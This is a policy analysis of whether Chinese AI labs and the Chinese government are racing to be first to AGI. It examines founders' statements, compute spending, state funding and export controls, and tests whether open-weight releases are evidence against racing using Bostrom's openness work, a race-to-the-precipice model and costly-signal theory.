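The fourth step could give a lab a reason to race, because the first lab whose AI can build a better AI might get further ahead of the others. Liang doesn't draw this conclusion in the transcript. He expects the AI era to produce many giant companies and would be content for DeepSeek to be one of them. He also thinks any company that tries to keep all the benefits for itself will be left behind.

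He does care about speed. A summary on Phoenix's finance site reports that he wants to cut the gap with the United States to six months, or even three, using a fraction of the computing power. The Chinese tech account Elsewhere, which collected his remarks from several people, quotes him as saying that DeepSeek builds its models first of all for its own researchers, because this is the fastest way to AGI.

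But a lab three months behind is still not first, so this ambition is more to keep up than to win. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked record, similarly finds that Liang "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". It adds that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over, and that the dangers of AGI never came up in the conversation.

### Alibaba

ChinaTalk reported that in early 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal". He defined it as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities. He argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry, since wages make up about half of the world's economic output. That is a reason to build AGI but not much of a reason to build it first, because even a modest share of such an industry would be worth a great deal.

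By September 2026, Wu was talking about superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. He told Alibaba Cloud's annual conference that the technical path to it was becoming clearer, according to 澎湃新闻's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW* (2026). He predicted that machines would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much thinking as all of humanity.

Wu also claimed "meaningful progress" on recursive self-improvement, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. In Alibaba's version, models identify their own limitations, design experiments and produce new training data. Neither report quotes Wu as saying he wants to reach superintelligence first. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, which covered the launch of Qwen4-Max in November,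 still described AGI as the company's primary goal.

### Z.ai, Moonshot and others

Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has come closest to saying that he wants to be first. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying the company needs to plan for AGI based on large models, with an "aim to lead the world". He also said that Z.ai was researching superintelligence and "superalignment", which means keeping AI systems under control once they are more capable than people. Leading the world could mean reaching AGI first, or it could mean having the best research or the most customers.

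Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". This shows how important he thinks AGI is, but not whether he cares who builds it. MiniMax's founder compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's year-long retreat in the 1930s, which suggests an emphasis on endurance more than speed. All these remarks date from early 2025 or before. Some executives were more doubtful at the time, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

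Tang and Yang spoke again in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference that Z.ai organised with Tsinghua University. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) includes a translation. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said at the conference that China had plenty of talent but perhaps too few people willing to take very risky bets. He said researchers preferred problems that someone had already shown to be solvable, and gave continual learning as one example of work they found hard to start on. Four months later, Liang told investors that continual learning was the next big step towards AGI.

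Founders who mainly want to sell software still have good reasons to talk about AGI, since a grand goal helps them raise money and recruit researchers. Their spending is therefore better evidence of their aims than what they say.

### Do the companies act on it?

DeepSeek's plans fit Liang's words fairly well. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI. It planned to spend the money from its first funding round on research and computing power, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. It plans to build its own large computing clusters, although Liang would rather buy chips than design them, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

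Some of DeepSeek's choices look odd for a lab in a hurry. It prices its API to recover the cost of the hardware in ten months. Liang told investors that customers would use almost as much if he doubled the price, so he is giving up money that could pay for more computing power, though export controls may have stopped him from spending it on the chips he wanted. DeepSeek's staff rarely work overtime and choose their own projects for about half their time. Liang defends this as the way to get good research, and he may be right, but labs that think a few months will decide the outcome don't usually work this way.

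Alibaba has announced the largest physical expansion. Wu wants its cloud business to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. The Daily Upside's *Can Alibaba Become a Serious Hyperscaler?* points out that this is roughly the capacity of all of China's data centres at the end of 2025.

Wu cited rising demand for AI to justify the target, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches new AI chip* (2026). An ordinary cloud company would give the same reason. But the data centres can also train models, so the target is consistent with either selling cloud services or trying to reach AGI.

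Alibaba's plan to train models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters is more specific, because Wu explicitly linked it to superintelligence. Alibaba also says customers and researchers will be able to connect up to 500,000 of its new V900 chips in one cluster. Giving a cluster of that size to its own Qwen team would be strong evidence of a push for superintelligence. So far, Alibaba has only described what the chip makes possible, and mass production isn't due until early 2027.

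Semafor reports that Z.ai plans to fund its work on AGI with the proceeds of a share listing in mainland China. It is hard to tell what this commits the company to, because Z.ai earns most of its revenue by selling access to general-purpose models, and a better GLM model would count both as progress towards AGI and as a new product. The same is true of Moonshot and its very large Kimi models.

### What does the government say about AGI?

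In an early-2025 article, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "believer", who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a "sceptic". The two disagreed most about the government.

The strongest official evidence for the view that China is trying to reach AGI first dates from spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, called for the "development of artificial general intelligence", the first time China's top leaders had used the term. The governments of Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong then announced their own AGI programmes.

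The sceptic replied that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, an article in People's Daily explained the term this way, contrasting AI that does many tasks with AI built for one. The industry ministry later included AGI in a round of research funding, along with humanoid robots and the metaverse. The goal was to have data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. Liang estimates that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips.

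More recent official language is also mixed. In February 2025, Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called the technology a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". But Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the party's science and technology commission, said around the same time that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

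The believer dismissed Ding's remark as diplomacy. A government that was racing would have reason to deny it, so the remark proves little by itself. The AI+ programme is better evidence because it directs what officials do, and its main goal is to get AI into wide use. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025 to discuss the government's annual work report. The final text mentioned AI+, wider use of large models, and phones and computers with AI built in, but it didn't adopt AGI as a goal.

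The government also sometimes slows companies down. Baidu had a demo version of its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for permission to release it publicly.

#### State money

The believer cited Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for the AI industry over five years, and a $47 billion state fund for semiconductors, as evidence that China was trying to reach AGI first. The sceptic answered that the bank's money came to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, the American data-centre project, and would also be spread over robots, new materials, drones and much else. State banks tend to avoid risk, so they are unlikely to back an AGI project that might fail. China would also want its own chip industry for economic and military reasons, regardless of AGI.

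ChinaTalk concluded that the sceptic had the stronger case, particularly on the government. It found no central AGI project and no sign that senior officials expected AGI soon. It also criticised the question for treating China as a single actor, because some founders dream of AGI while officials want practical results.

Some of the sceptic's evidence is now out of date. In early 2025, no major Chinese AI start-up was valued at more than $3.3 billion, apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. DeepSeek's first funding round, in June 2026, valued it at more than $50 billion. A state-backed AI fund considered leading that round but contributed about $150 million, or 2% of the total. In October, some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined another round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

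The Chinese government may be investing in DeepSeek for reasons other than reaching AGI first. HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI* relays a Bloomberg report that Beijing is starting to treat frontier AI developers as national assets to nurture, protect and eventually turn into exports, as it once did with steel mills and shipyards. A government that thinks of AI this way wants a large share of the world market and has no particular need to reach human-level AI before the United States does.

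### Is China running other races instead?

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from 2026, offers an alternative to both sides of the ChinaTalk debate. It agrees that Chinese companies are competing hard, but argues that they mostly compete in three other ways:

- **Efficiency.** Labs try to get more performance out of fewer chips, with methods such as mixture of experts and quantisation.
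- **Adoption.** Companies try to get more people to use their models, at home and abroad.
- **Physical integration.** Companies put AI into cars, phones, smart glasses and robots. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE, for instance, have launched a phone with an assistant that can operate apps by itself.

In this account, Chinese developers talk about AGI as a turning point in history less than American developers do, though Liang and Wu are among the exceptions.

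These are large exceptions, since they run two of the most important labs in China, and Tang and Yang have made similar statements. Companies can also compete in the three races while trying to reach AGI first. Liang told investors that he cuts costs partly so that DeepSeek can train larger models. Sales of phones and cloud services can also pay for research.

Brookings describes the Chinese approach as "a fundamentally different bet" on the future of AI, but also says that a shortage of chips and money partly forced it on the companies. If the shortage is the main reason, they might make the same bet as their American rivals once they had enough of both. Brookings's description is more convincing when applied to the state, because the state steers companies towards robots and manufacturing through AI+ and has made "embodied AI" a target industry in its latest five-year plan.

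### How far apart are the resources?

The United States is ahead on every measure in the table, but by very different amounts.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Planned yearly spending per large company | $17.5 billion (Alibaba's 2025 plan) | $162.5 billion (average of four companies, 2026) |
| All data centres, end of 2025 | About 20 GW | About 36 GW |
| One company's target for 2032 | More than 20 GW (Alibaba) | 38 GW (Microsoft) |
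| Largest training run with a public estimate | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |

The ratio in the first row comes from two announced totals. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, or about $52.4 billion, over three years. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion for 2026. The four American companies therefore planned to spend, on average, about nine times as much per year as Alibaba, though Alibaba has since said it will expand its investment.

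The United States has less than twice as much data-centre capacity as China. But the largest American training run used about 25 times as much computing power as the largest known Chinese one, and Liang has said that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States. These figures aren't directly comparable, because data centres also run ordinary websites and business software, but they suggest that China is much shorter of advanced chips than of the buildings and electricity needed to run them.

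A rough calculation shows what the shortage means for one lab. Liang put DeepSeek's supply at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If these are comparable to the H100, each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a lab might get 40% of that in practice. In a day, the chips would do

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

At that rate, DeepSeek could match the largest known Chinese training run in about a month. Matching Grok 4 would take about two years and leave no chips for experiments or customers. Training with less precise arithmetic might halve that time, but the model would still be out of date before it was finished.

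Liang also said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from its first funding round. He put those models at about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for Chinese models. Moonshot has since reached 104 billion with Kimi K3. US labs don't publish these numbers, so outsiders can't check his figure for American models.

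### Constraint or lack of ambition?

Low spending is weak evidence that a Chinese company isn't trying to reach AGI first. A lab that wants AGI above everything else but can buy only 20,000 chips will train the same modest models as a lab that needs only 20,000 chips for its chatbot.

The believer said that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if US export controls let them. The sceptic replied that China had gained more than a million AI chips in 2024 but had scattered them among small clusters, many of them underused. The sceptic thought investors who really expected AGI would have pooled the chips, and concluded that China lacked belief in AGI rather than chips.

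The chip shortage looks more real now. Moonshot had to turn away new users in July 2026, and Wu said in September that supply shortages were limiting how fast Alibaba Cloud could grow. Liang told investors that DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what it could afford, and that it was nowhere near the point where larger models stop getting better. He was asking for money, so he had a reason to blame a lack of resources. But he had said much the same to Yu in 2024, when he wasn't raising funds, telling him that money had never been DeepSeek's problem but bans on advanced chips were.

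Several kinds of evidence could separate a lack of chips from a lack of ambition:

- **What a lab does with new resources.** DeepSeek has raised more than $20 billion since June 2026. If it spends most of this on much larger training runs, chips and money were holding it back. If it spends it mainly on sales staff and data centres for customers, they weren't.
- **How it divides the chips it has.** A lab that puts AGI first would keep a large share for research even when customers were waiting. No Chinese lab publishes this figure.
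- **What it gives up.** DeepSeek has neglected its consumer products and stayed out of video, which costs it revenue and suggests that Liang means what he says about AGI. Alibaba hasn't yet had to make such an obvious sacrifice, because its AI spending also serves its cloud business.
- **Whether anyone pools chips.** ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would change its mind if the government or large investors rapidly concentrated resources and began to talk differently about AGI.

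After the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of it to protect China's own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that expected AGI within a few years and thought being first would be decisive would probably have let its labs buy every H200 they could get. Beijing may instead be preparing for a long contest in which it can't rely on American suppliers. The decision is strong evidence that the government isn't rushing to reach AGI within a few years, though it may still want to lead eventually.

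### How strong is the evidence for each actor?

The grades in the table are based on public evidence up to November 2026. "Strong" means repeated statements or costly actions support the point, "moderate" means the evidence also fits ordinary business or industrial policy, and "weak" means the only evidence is an ambiguous remark or two.

| Actor | Says it aims for AGI | Acts on that aim | Wants to be first |
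|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Strong: Liang has said so since at least 2024 | Strong for its size: it turns down other business | Weak: it wants to narrow the gap with the US and expects many winners |
| Alibaba | Strong: AGI in 2025, superintelligence in 2026 | Moderate: most of the spending also serves cloud customers | No clear evidence |
| Z.ai | Strong: Tang's statements and the listing plans | Moderate: its AGI research is also its product | Weak: an "aim to lead the world" |
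| Moonshot | Moderate: a clear statement, but an old one | Moderate: very large models, which it also sells | No clear evidence |
| Central government | Weak: an ambiguous term in 2023 | Weak: most support goes to applications and chips | Weak for AGI, though it has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030 |

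## Does openness show that a developer is not racing?

Statements, spending and chip supplies leave some doubt about whether any Chinese lab is trying to reach AGI before its rivals. The labs' open releases seem to offer a short cut:

1. A developer that thought being first would be decisive would hide its methods and its best models.
2. Several Chinese developers publish theirs.
3. So those developers probably don't think being first is decisive, which means they aren't racing.

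The labs are only partly open, because they publish weights and many of their methods but withhold their training data and most of their training code. The bigger problem with the argument is its assumption that a racing developer would keep its work secret. That assumption fits a developer that has something its rivals lack, but most Chinese labs have spent the past few years catching up.

Even if openness did show that a lab isn't racing, it wouldn't show that the lab has no interest in AGI. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese labs will probably follow closely if US labs build superintelligence, just as the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. A founder who believes that such a lead wouldn't last could pursue AGI and still publish everything along the way.

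### Who makes this argument?

The clearest argument that openness shows a developer is not racing appears in *It's common to compare AI developments to the Space Race*, an editorial on the technology news site Neowin, published soon after DeepSeek released R1. The editorial argues that companies in a true race would "hold all their secrets close to their chest", and that China as a country wouldn't let American businesses profit from its models if it were racing them. It concludes that AI companies are engaged in ordinary economic competition.

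While the United States was racing to the Moon, NASA showed its crewed launches on live television, and the 1958 law that created the agency required it to share information about its work as widely as practicable. A Neowin editorial nonetheless contrasts the Chinese labs' openness with the secrecy of the American and Soviet space programmes. Neowin also welcomes openness because it could bring AGI sooner, but that gives anyone in a hurry to reach AGI a reason to be open.

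Better-known critics of the race story don't rely on this argument. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke base their case on China's development plans and the lack of any large state project to build AGI. They mention open models, but say Beijing supports them for the goodwill China gains and the advantage of having developers everywhere build on its technology.

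Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. It quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The article's evidence is that the AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, that Beijing hasn't pooled computing power, and that Chinese labs invest far less than American ones. This evidence doesn't depend on openness, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors could be right about China even if the argument from openness fails.

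In *Has the AI race shifted*, a commentary in Fortune, Shao and Graylin (2026) deny that Chinese openness came from "some grand strategy" and say private companies were adapting to a shortage of chips. If so, the companies would have published regardless of their views on AGI, and outsiders can learn little about their aims from their publishing.

### What makes a signal costly?

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner ask how governments and companies can show their intentions in AI. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it failed to keep its word. They describe four ways a signal can be costly. The last column of the table applies each to open models.

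| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from the CSET brief | Closest case among open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test AI models | Moonshot's promise to release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Publishing weights that nobody can recall |
| Installment costs | Later | Tools that account for the use of chips in data centres | Continuing to release each new generation |
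| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset the cost over time | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Releasing weights under a licence that lets the developer charge large hosts |

The last row applies to Moonshot, which collects money from companies that host Kimi. The more it collects, the less the release costs it, and the weaker the release is as evidence of any motive other than profit.

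An expensive open release is evidence that a lab is not racing only if the same release would cost a racing lab more. Suppose a release costs a lab $50 million in lost sales whether or not it is racing. Accepting that loss shows that the lab can afford it or expects something in return, but not whether the lab is racing.

Openness shows that a developer is not racing if the developer is ahead, but not if it is behind. A lab with a model that its rivals couldn't match for another six months gives up much of that lead when it publishes the weights and explains the method. If it thought six months could decide the outcome, it would need an extraordinary reason to do so. A lab that is four months behind gives the leader a model worse than the one the leader already has. Publishing may help other followers, but the leader is the rival it most needs to overtake.

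#### Why papers may cost a follower more than weights

A lab that is behind overall can still have a better technique, so DeepSeek's papers on efficient training are more useful to US labs than its weights. US labs have little use for the weights of a model weaker than their own, but they can apply a good method on far more chips than DeepSeek has.

Liang Wenfeng estimates that China has 5% as much computing power as the United States. In a hypothetical case with the same ratio, one developer has 1 unit of computing power and another has 20, and the smaller developer finds a method that doubles what it can get from each chip.

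| | Smaller developer | Larger developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 1 | 20 | 1 to 20 |
| Smaller developer keeps the method secret | 2 | 20 | 1 to 10 |
| Smaller developer publishes it | 2 | 40 | 1 to 20 |

A smaller developer that publishes its methods loses the whole advantage they gave it. A follower that was racing should therefore be more reluctant to publish its best training methods than its weights, and DeepSeek's willingness to publish both is some evidence that it isn't racing. Neowin reports that Meta began analyzing R1 to improve its own Llama models, so the loss is real. It may still be small, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could already have had similar methods. They publish so little about training that outsiders can't tell.

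### Why a racing follower might still publish

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) examined how openness would affect the world, not what it reveals about a developer. He expected openness to narrow the gaps between developers late in a race, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them could stay near the front.

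He worried about how this would affect the leader. If the leader needs six months to make a powerful system safe after finishing it, a two-year lead gives it enough time, but with a four-month lead a less careful rival may overtake it. For the same reason, the leader might reject a safety measure that slows its system down. Openness can therefore make a race more dangerous even if the lab that publishes doesn't want to win it.

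A lab that is racing to catch up doesn't narrow the gap directly through its own releases, since the leader can read the papers too. It can still gain by borrowing other open labs' improvements, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek's sparse attention, or by letting outside companies run its models for customers, which leaves more of its own chips free for training. Shao and Graylin mention the saving on computing equipment but don't connect it to a race.

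Openness also helps labs hire. Bostrom observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, and thought this preference was probably strongest among the most talented young ones, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. Liang has given a similar reason for DeepSeek's openness. A lab trying to be first needs those researchers at least as much as a lab trying to sell a chatbot.

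*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economics paper, treats releasing a model as a choice between faster technical growth, helped by outside contributions to an open model, and immediate profit from selling API access to a closed one. The paper is about companies that maximise profit, but its reasoning weakens the argument that openness shows a developer is not racing, because a developer that cared more about progress than about this year's sales would have more reason to release its models openly.

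How much a lab gains from openness depends on what outsiders contribute. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026), an interview study, gives some reason to doubt that they contribute much. One participant said that commercial competition leaves "hardly any collaboration" between big companies, even when they release their models. Another said that companies struggle to agree on who deserves credit for a model, because the contributions of computing power, data and algorithms are hard to separate. Chinese labs avoid this problem by copying published methods without a formal partnership, so they may gain more from each other's openness than the interviews suggest.

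#### OpenAI as a precedent

When Bostrom wrote, the leading Western labs published much of their research, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. He quoted Elon Musk, one of its founders, who wanted to give AI to as many people as possible so that no small group could have it alone. OpenAI now keeps its best models closed, and The Wire China article counts it among the American companies racing to AGI. Its early openness was a poor guide to how it would behave near the frontier.

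OpenAI may not have been racing at first and may have changed its mind later. If so, openness is evidence only about a developer's aims at the time, while people who worry about a race to AGI mostly want to know what labs will do when AGI seems close.

Bostrom noted that a project could start open, collect the benefits, and close when secrecy became valuable. He concluded that a reversible policy of openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits of advanced AI. DeepSeek can't take back R1, but it has made no binding promise about its future models.

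### Can knowing more about rivals make a race more dangerous?

If only racing labs had reasons for secrecy, a closed lab would look suspicious. A well-known model of AI races suggests that cautious labs may have reasons too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
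- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

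Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n).

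More teams or more enmity mean less safety, and a larger role for skill means more.

Now suppose everyone's capability is public. The leading team can see exactly how far ahead it is and needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up. If the gap is Δ, it chooses

s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the runner-up would have to take so much risk to overtake that winning would be worth no more to it than losing. A leader far ahead can be careful, but a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

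Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Skill matters a lot, high enmity (µ = 2, e = 1) | Skill matters little, lower enmity (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. It is usually most dangerous when every team's capability is public. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

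Sharing a method also changes the gap between teams, which is otherwise random in the model. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If publishing research cuts its lead to 0.3, the chance rises to 70%. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to build trust. If sharing also halved enmity to 0.5, the chance would return to 40%.

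The model assumes that the teams are racing, so it can't show whether Chinese labs are. It also assumes more secrecy than is possible, since people can measure a closed AI model's ability through its API. Still, a lab that feared a dangerous race could reasonably decide to publish less, and from outside it would look like a lab that kept quiet because it was racing.

### How much should a release change someone's mind?

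Releasing open models or papers is evidence that a lab isn't racing only if labs that aren't racing are more likely to release them than labs that are. The larger that difference in likelihood, the stronger the evidence.

In a hypothetical group of 200 labs, 100 are racing and 100 are not. Of those not racing, 80 publish their models. The racing labs are all followers and lose little by publishing, so 60 of them publish too. Of the 140 labs that publish, 80 are not racing. Learning that a lab publishes its models therefore raises the probability that it isn't racing from 50% to 80/140, or about 57%.

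If the racing labs are leaders, perhaps only 10 of them publish. Then 80 of the 90 open labs aren't racing, so the probability that an open lab isn't racing rises to 89%. The table also shows what to conclude about a lab that withholds its models.

| Invented case | Non-racing labs that publish | Racing labs that publish | Chance an open lab isn't racing | Chance a closed lab isn't racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
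| Followers | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Leaders | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Leaders with sales to protect | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

The last row is probably more realistic for leaders than the second, because many would keep their models closed to protect sales even if they had no interest in reaching AGI first. In that case, a leader that keeps its models closed is only slightly more likely to be racing than not. OpenAI's secrecy would be weak evidence that it is racing, so stronger evidence has to come from what it says and spends.

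How sure someone is after a release also depends on how sure they were before it. With the figures for followers, someone who began 80% sure that DeepSeek wasn't racing would become 84% sure, and someone who began 20% sure would become 25% sure, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

A long record of releases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company may make all of them as a result of a single decision to publish its models. If each release were independent evidence, ten of them would raise the probability that a lab is not racing from 50% to about 95%, even for a follower. A new release is stronger evidence if something has changed since the last one, such as the lab's rank or its need for money.

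Most Chinese releases so far belong in the row for followers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the hardest to place, because it comes much closer to the best US models in Moonshot's own tests than in an independent ranking. A lab acts on its own view of where it stands, which may differ from the view of outsiders.

### Openness as a way to compete

Some analysts see the same releases as a competitive move. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, a September analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) presents open models as a challenge to the American bet on frontier models. According to the summary, that bet could be losing ground to "a cheaper, open alternative". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly counts China's lead in open models among the country's strengths in a contest over platforms, alongside factory robots and electricity supply.

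*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats releasing a model openly as a possible response to competitors, one that can cut a developer's costs or win customers who care about price. In the paper's model, developers can also choose to be partly open, which fits Alibaba's mix of open, restricted and closed models.

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses the term "strategic market openness" for releases that serve a company's wider goals. OpenAI's business is to have the best model, while Meta can also use a good model as a tool for its other businesses. The paper suggests that the popularity of DeepSeek and Qwen may fit Chinese companies' efforts to stay competitive under trade restrictions.

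The theory doesn't always predict which company will publish. A participant in the interview study thought start-ups were unlikely to release their models because "the model itself is all they have", whereas big companies have other services to sell. But in November 2026, the start-up Moonshot released its best general model and the giant Alibaba withheld its own.

Open releases can be a way to compete, which undermines the argument that open labs aren't racing but doesn't show that they are. Competition for customers would be most strongly linked to a race to AGI if Chinese labs were deliberately trying to ruin American labs by destroying their revenue. Shao and Graylin report that some US commentators compare the releases to "dumping", or selling goods abroad below cost to drive out local producers. Shao and Graylin themselves reject the charge. The charge is also weak evidence of a race,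 because a Chinese lab that wanted sales or prestige would release the same cheap model whatever happened to OpenAI's income.

#### A lever for the state

Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* treats open models as a way for Beijing to compete. It reports that Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from the Japanese government. People found from its configuration files that it was built on DeepSeek-V3. Another model with Japanese government funding, from the lab Abeja, is built on Qwen.

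Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution that can spread a resource can also "meter it". Beijing can't restrict weights that Rakuten already has, but it could withhold the next version, which would do more harm each year as the old one fell behind. A government planning to do this would want today's releases to be generous, so generous releases don't rule out such a plan.

Beijing allows the releases, which is somewhat better evidence about the government than about the labs. It suggests that officials don't regard today's models as secrets that could decide a contest with the United States, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with a much stronger model. In summer 2026, The Wire China noted that open weights had suited Beijing so far but that limits might now be necessary, and the October draft proposed some.

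### What does publication rule out?

People who see openness as a good sign can make the more modest claim that a lab publishing its weights and methods isn't running a completely secret project, and that outsiders can check what it has released.

Such checks are useful because people with something to sell often exaggerate their rivals' progress. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. At the time, nobody could have tested the claim by downloading a model. Today, American and British government testers can measure what a Chinese open model can do, and a company that claims the model is terrifyingly advanced has to explain their results.

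Accurate information doesn't always calm people, though. On the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the release "shows that the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke it. Neowin saw the same release as proof that there was no race. The CSET brief warns that companies can send signals they never intended, as DeepSeek may have done with R1, and that officials can misread signals if they lack the context.

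The third point in favour of openness is that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. This limits how much of the technology any one lab can keep to itself, but only up to the level of the latest release. Someone who thinks AGI will bring a decisive advantage will care most about the models that come after that release.

All three points are weaker if secrecy fails anyway. Two legal scholars writing in Lawfare describe AI knowledge as "leaky" because rivals quickly copy and distil it. If they are right, a racing developer loses less by publishing, since its methods would soon get out. Secrecy would also protect American labs less than they hope.

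### What stays hidden?

Bostrom imagined a fully open lab with cameras and microphones always on, so that outsiders could listen to research discussions and management meetings. No lab is nearly this open. The information the Chinese labs still keep private would matter a good deal in a race.

Unreleased models are the most obvious gap in this evidence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competition between AI companies, assumes that outsiders see a company's new abilities only after a delay, when the company deploys them. If a lab releases every model six months after first using it internally, the public record will look complete but will always be six months old. This delay could matter a great deal if the lab uses the newer model to speed up its own research. There is no public evidence that a Chinese lab has a much stronger general model in reserve, but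 published weights and papers can't rule it out.

The labs also keep their training data private. Bostrom expected that once everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in data and computing power. A racing lab could therefore publish its algorithms and still keep any advantage it has in data.

A lab's plans are harder to find out about than its methods. DeepSeek published the formulas it used to train R1, but much of what people know about Liang's plan for reaching AGI comes from a leaked meeting with investors.

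Bostrom thought that openness about goals and safety techniques was more clearly beneficial than openness about science and code. If developers know each other's aims and expect to share in the benefits, they have less reason to cut corners to be first. The Chinese labs publish their methods more freely than their plans. Bostrom thought that sharing methods would make a race closer, and hoped that sharing plans would help developers trust each other.

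### What would tell a racing lab from a competitive one?

A Chinese lab's decision about whether to release a model openly would be most informative if the lab clearly led the world on independent tests. A release would then give rivals something they didn't have, so a racing lab would have a strong reason to withhold the model.

| Situation | A lab racing to AGI would probably | A lab competing for users would probably |
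|---|---|---|
| Its model leads the world | Withhold the weights and the method | Release or withhold the weights, depending on sales |
| It finds a much better training method | Stop publishing about it | Publish it if that helps with hiring or chip support |
| It has a strong model that is too expensive to sell | Use it for research inside the company | Wait until it is cheaper to run |
| Someone asks for a binding promise to publish future models | Refuse, or insist on a way out | Consider it if customers would pay for the certainty |

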